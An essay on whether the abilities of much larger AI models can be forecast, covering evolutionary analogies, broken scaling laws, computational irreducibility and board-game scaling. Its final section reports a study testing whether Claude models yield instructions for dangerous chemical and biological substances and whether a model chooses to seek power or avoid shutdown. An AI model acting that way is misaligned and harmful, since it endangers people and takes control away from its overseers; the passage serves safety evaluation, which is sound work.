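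Suppose breeders select horses for speed for a thousand generations, then start selecting for the ability to count. Counting might improve quickly at first, because the breeders would not yet have used up the easy improvements. Someone who had followed only the horses' speed would not have predicted this.

AI developers want useful systems and test for usefulness throughout development. If they make each easy improvement when they find it, few improvements should arrive all at once. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise much more smoothly than our ancestors' abilities did.

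Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay online. Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but he thought Christiano had missed what human evolution shows about possible designs. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, yet brains that evolved to chip flint and outwit other people turned out to be able to design nuclear power plants. A small change to a design can therefore make it work in many new fields at once, and AI developers might come across such a change too.

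Yudkowsky could be right that such a change exists, and Christiano could still be right to expect that developers who constantly test for usefulness will find weaker versions of it first. They disagree partly about how thoroughly developers search.

Ngo doubts that AI researchers search thoroughly enough for simple but powerful changes to their systems, and he gave only a 30% chance that humans would continually pursue all of them. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Ngo also suspects that nobody who had never seen culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. A commenter on his post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, replies that what developers search for matters more than how well they search. Culture did little for an individual animal's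 immediate chances of survival, but it is plainly useful, and developers are looking for usefulness.

Christiano's reply works best for abilities that developers reward and measure. GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers was instead a by-product of learning to predict text. Developers don't train for such by-products directly, much as evolution did not select directly for some human abilities. Reinforcement learning on useful tasks is closer to what Christiano describes, but progress there has not always been smooth, as the jump from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1 showed.

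### Brains of modern size, long before writing

Christiano and Yudkowsky both treat human abilities mainly as a product of evolution. A different objection is that many of them came from culture, the knowledge people pass on to each other.

Fossil skulls support this objection. The chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* uses skull volume to estimate that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons, and that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion. It estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, a species that lived several hundred thousand years ago, had 76 to 90 billion, which is within the range of people today. Writing came much later, about 5,000 years ago, and spaceflight began less than 70 years ago.

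An observer 100,000 years ago could have studied living humans, with brains as large as ours, and still not have foreseen writing. Larger brains may have been necessary for writing, but something else must have changed afterwards. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mostly to accumulated knowledge and much less to individual cleverness. One of his examples is John Franklin's British expedition, whose 129 men all died after their ships became trapped in Arctic ice in the 1840s. The Inuit, whose brains were no larger, had long survived in the same region because they had inherited generations of knowledge about hunting seals and building snow houses.

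Culture could also explain why the change looks so abrupt. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. If each generation has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average. Suppose a group invents one new skill per generation:

| Chance of copying a skill correctly | Skills the group has at any time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
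| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising copying accuracy from 90% to 99% is a small improvement for each learner, but it gives the group ten times as many skills. A slightly better memory could be enough to produce that improvement. Steady progress in an underlying ability can therefore cause a sudden change in the result, as with the arithmetic problems in which one wrong step makes the answer wrong. An observer who knew the formula and had measured how accurately chimpanzees copy each other could have predicted that better copying would give a group more skills, but it would have been much harder to predict that it would lead to writing.

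If the human leap came from starting to accumulate knowledge, AI may not repeat it, because language models already learn from a large part of what people have written. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also argues that the leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes don't record what an animal learns during its life, so before culture most of that learning was lost when the animal died. A trained model's parameters store what it has learned, and developers can copy them exactly.

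Yudkowsky replied to this objection in 2013 that humans may be only slightly past the threshold, because they pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, while AI systems could copy themselves and share complete skills. He also doubted that every important threshold had already been crossed. The 10,000 cooperating agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem may be an early example of what AI systems can gain by communicating and working in large numbers. But nobody can measure how much of the possible benefit of sharing knowledge humans have already gained.

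### One leap among many increases in size

Herculano-Houzel points out that a gorilla's brain is about three times the size of a baboon's, and a human's is about three times the size of a gorilla's. Only the second increase was followed by writing. Brain size varies by a factor of about 100,000 across all mammals, enough for ten threefold increases in a row, and large brains evolved several times independently. The human case shows that a leap in abilities is possible, but people pick it out because of how it turned out, so it can't show how often a threefold increase leads to one.

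Herculano-Houzel suggests that adding neurons may do more for a brain that is already large, perhaps because new abilities appear once the brain passes certain thresholds. This could explain why gorillas are not as far ahead of baboons as humans are of gorillas. But she does not say where the thresholds might be, and brains don't provide a scale for AI systems.

Under the Chinchilla rule, tripling a model's parameters takes nine times the training compute. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore allows about three triplings, each comparable to the increase in brain size from ape to human. Expecting three comparable leaps in ability would be a mistake. The increase in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3 amounted to more than four triplings, and it brought passable translations and learning from examples in the prompt, which are much smaller changes than the one from apes to humans.

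The comparison does give forecasters a reason to be careful about ruling out an ability in much larger models just because today's models lack it. Chimpanzees' inability to write was poor evidence about what a primate with three times as many neurons could eventually do.

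## Is there anything about a larger system that no method could reveal in advance?

No argument so far proves that no method could predict the abilities of a much larger AI system, but several prove narrower limits. Past scores alone can't rule out a later change in the trend, nobody can predict every move of a better chess player without being able to play as well, and nobody can extrapolate scores on a test that doesn't exist. Forecasters can sometimes get around these limits by finding other evidence or asking a less detailed question.

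### Curves that agree until the data runs out

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of results, and some of them part ways just after the last one. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, give a formula for curves that bend. It joins several power laws, which on logarithmic axes look like straight lines connected by bends. With a single bend, the formula is

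y = a + b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−k × f)

where y is a model's error and x is its scale, such as its number of parameters or the amount of training data. The constant a is the error that no amount of scale would remove, b sets the height of the curve, and c sets its slope before the bend. The other three constants describe the bend: d is the scale at which it happens, k is how much steeper the curve becomes, and f is how gradual the change is.

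Take an invented case in which the largest existing model is 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and a bend lies ahead at 10,000 times. With a = 0, b = 1, c = 0.1 and k = 0.4, the error is as follows:

| Scale | No bend | Sharp bend (f = 0.1) | Gradual bend (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 63.1% | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 1,000 (largest model so far) | 50.1% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
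| 10,000 | 39.8% | 38.7% | 30.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 25.1% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The gradual bend lowers the largest model's error by almost two percentage points, so a forecaster with fairly precise results could detect it in advance. The sharp bend lowers it by less than a billionth of a point. If repeated training runs differed by half a point, it would take more than 10¹⁸ runs to tell the sharp curve from the straight one. Yet after a thousandfold increase in scale from the largest model, the error is 25% on the straight curve and 4% on the sharp one.

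Caballero and colleagues found this limit in a real task. They trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples, and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each amount. The curve became steeper at around 415 examples. They could predict the rest of it only when they included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the bend. When they repeated this with noise-free simulated results, they still needed results from at least 415 examples. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp bend that lies far enough beyond the data.

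The curve is never perfectly straight, so someone who had infinitely precise results and knew that the formula was exactly right could find the bend. But nobody has such results, and a real model may not follow the formula. The argument therefore does establish a limit, but only for a forecaster who has nothing except earlier results on the same measure. Other evidence, such as accuracy per step or van Adrichem and colleagues' hints, can reveal progress that all-or-nothing scores miss.

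Simple curves have often held over large increases in scale. Kaplan's law for loss held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI's curve for GPT-4 held over the four leading up to that model. Caballero and colleagues' formula predicted the largest GPT-3 model's scores on some tasks from those of the seven smaller models, although the largest was 13 times the size of the next. On many other tasks, scores varied too much between training runs for seven models to be enough. The formula extrapolated more accurately than all four simpler formulas they tested on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. But most of their tests included results from around the bend, so they show that the formula can follow a bend once it has begun but are little evidence that it can predict one beforehand.

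The further a forecast extrapolates, the more likely the trend is to bend along the way. If every tenfold increase in scale had a 10% chance of containing a sharp bend, the chance of at least one would be 8% over a 6.7-fold increase, the distance covered by Krajewski and colleagues' forecasts, and 27% over a thousandfold increase. Nobody knows the true rate, which probably differs between measures. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises the usual practice of fitting a single curve, on the grounds that even flexible formulas leave the extrapolation uncertain.

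Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about dates when they warn that a trendline can't be used to predict when the trend will end. The bend that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss is an example.

### Processes with no shortcut

A different argument applies even if the forecaster knows exactly how the system works. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position on any future date without working through the days in between. Wolfram argues that many other processes have no such formula.

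His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some produce stripes that are easy to predict. Others produce patterns so intricate that there seems to be no way to find the values at the millionth step except by computing every earlier step.

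A forecaster who knows the starting state and rules of an irreducible process exactly still has to work through every step to predict the result. In a chaotic process, by contrast, a small error in the starting information grows until the forecast is useless. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has become as large as the disks the ball bounces off. A better measurement of the starting position would help a little.

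Training a neural network could be a process of this kind. Even with the program, the training text and the random seed, a developer may have to run the training to learn the result. Nobody has proved that training is irreducible. If it is, that would only rule out a shortcut to the exact value of every parameter, which forecasters rarely want to know.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether a less detailed question can have an easy answer. They took Wolfram's 256 rules, merged neighbouring cells into groups, discarded some of the information about each group and looked for a rule that described how the groups changed. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

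Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld put its cells into groups of three and gave a group the value 1 only if all three of its cells were 1. The groups then follow a very simple rule, in which a group stays at 1 only if both its neighbors are also 1. A solid block of 1s therefore loses one group from each end at every step of the simple rule, which equals three steps of the original. A block of 99 groups will be gone after 50 steps, or 150 of the original. One can work that out without simulating anything, but the simple rule doesn't show where the remaining scattered 1s will be.

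The result is weaker for rule 110, the only rule in the set that was known to be irreducible. The easiest prediction they found for it is that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row, which is not very interesting. They also do not know whether rule 146 is irreducible. They found no simpler description of 16 rules, and could not tell whether none exists or their computers were too slow to find one. So an irreducible process can have predictable features, but they may not be the ones people care about.

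Physics offers more useful cases. *Prediction* (2010) describes the roughly 10²⁵ molecules of air in an office. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is easy to predict. Similarly, in Ganguli and colleagues' comparison, climate is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

A model's loss is an average too, but abilities are harder to classify. The ability to add three-digit numbers is also a summary, since many different settings of the parameters would produce it. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's programming results without knowing any of its parameters. Irreducibility therefore doesn't show that abilities are unpredictable.

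It may apply better to Zhao and colleagues' addition networks, because the only known way to find out which random seeds will succeed is to train the networks. A forecaster can still estimate what share will succeed. If training turns out to be the only way to discover an ability, a developer can at least look for it before releasing the model.

### Foreseeing a better player

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own. He called this a point at which "our models must be discarded", and reported that writers who tried to imagine the world beyond it felt "an opaque wall across the future".

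*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives a short proof of this. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move you predicted. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to people working without a computer, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it. It also fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves. And it rules out only exact prediction. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a person can still honestly give each of them a 5% chance, though that forecast isn't very useful.

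You can predict the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities you would have given for Deep Blue. Your forecast for the next move is the same against either opponent, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

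Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can confidently predict that you will arrive. A reader of the essay compared this to a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months ahead without knowing when the heating will switch on.

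These predictions depend on knowing what the system is trying to achieve and that it is able to achieve it. You have to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight and can find the way. Both are easy to know for a chess program, but a forecaster can't assume how good a much larger language model will be at a task, because that is what they are trying to find out. Someone has to measure how ability grows with scale, and a board game is a convenient place to do that.

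### From small boards to large ones

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules stay the same on a board of any size, but the game gets much harder as the board grows. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. He then made saved versions of the networks play each other, 1,024 games per pair, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use.

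On every board, the best rating stayed flat while compute was too low for the program to learn anything, then climbed steadily and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games, and by the Elo formula, one with ten times as much should win about 95%.

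Board size also had a regular effect. With each extra row, doing better than random play took about four times as much compute, and perfect play took about seven times as much. At that rate, perfect play on a 9 × 9 board takes about 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3 × 3 board. Jones found that curves fitted only to small boards accurately predicted results on larger ones, and that the error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit.

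Jones had wondered whether performance would show spikes, which might have meant that a program had hit on some key insight, but it showed none. This is good evidence that a forecaster can predict how strong a program will be without knowing how it will play. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because a bigger Hex board is a harder version of a problem the forecaster already knows, with the same rules. Jones warned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, but those are also board games with simple rules.

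### Tests that nobody has written

Outside games, people may not know all the rules. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. They wouldn't know the physics that explains why it works and might not recognise it as a way to cool a room, so they could hardly have listed building air conditioners among the abilities to watch for.

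Forecasters routinely face a milder version of this problem, because they can't extrapolate a score without a test and some earlier scores on it. Nobody could have plotted a trend in how well language models predict reoffending before Ganguli and colleagues thought of testing it. Yudkowsky was partly describing this limitation when he remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss chart.

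The argument is certainly correct as a claim about extrapolation, but it is nearly true by definition. It doesn't show that people can't think of the right test. Once someone does, they can run it on existing models and make a forecast from the results, with the usual difficulties. But no forecaster can prove that the list of tests is complete.

A forecaster can also reasonably expect a more capable model to do better on most tests that people will write next year, because scores on different tests tend to rise together. This correlation is why Epoch AI can summarise a model with a single number. But an ability that depends on a new kind of skill could easily be an exception.

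### Behaviours too rare to show up in testing

Developers can miss an ability even when they have a test for it, because a model may show it only once in a million requests. They typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while its users may send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use the smaller set of prompts to estimate what will happen across the larger one.

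A prompt can have a small chance of producing a behaviour even if it doesn't do so when someone tries it. The researchers estimate this chance for each prompt, either from the probabilities the model gives to particular words or by running the prompt many times. If p is the chance for the riskiest of n prompts, the negative logarithm of p tends to fall as a power law in n. They fit this law to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample and extend it to larger n.

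Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest prompt in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest in a thousand has a chance of one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so the value falls by a third when the number of prompts grows tenfold. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Number of prompts | Negative logarithm | Chance for the riskiest prompt |
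|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who tried each of the first thousand prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But among a million prompts, at least one would probably produce the instructions fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a simpler statistical method did worse and underestimated the risk about twice as often, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

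They also forecast whether a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, depending on the instructions a business had given it. The forecast for the highest probability of such a choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where none of the instructions in the sample had made the choice more likely than not.

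Some of the forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in how often people use one finished model. The model and its training compute stay the same, so the forecasts reduce some uncertainty about existing models but don't address what a larger one could do. They also require prompts in the test and in real use to come from the same source, a condition that attackers who adapt to the model would break.

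Its basic idea could still apply, though. If a small model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, it has a trace of the ability that a pass-or-fail score would miss. OpenAI used such traces to forecast GPT-4's programming results.

The method also requires someone to name the behaviour first. A developer who measures only the chance that a model gives instructions for making chlorine gas will learn nothing about a danger that nobody has thought of. A broader definition, such as any answer that a chemist would consider dangerous, would catch more unforeseen dangers. But the chemist would still have to recognise the danger, which the 11th-century reader of the blueprint could not have done.
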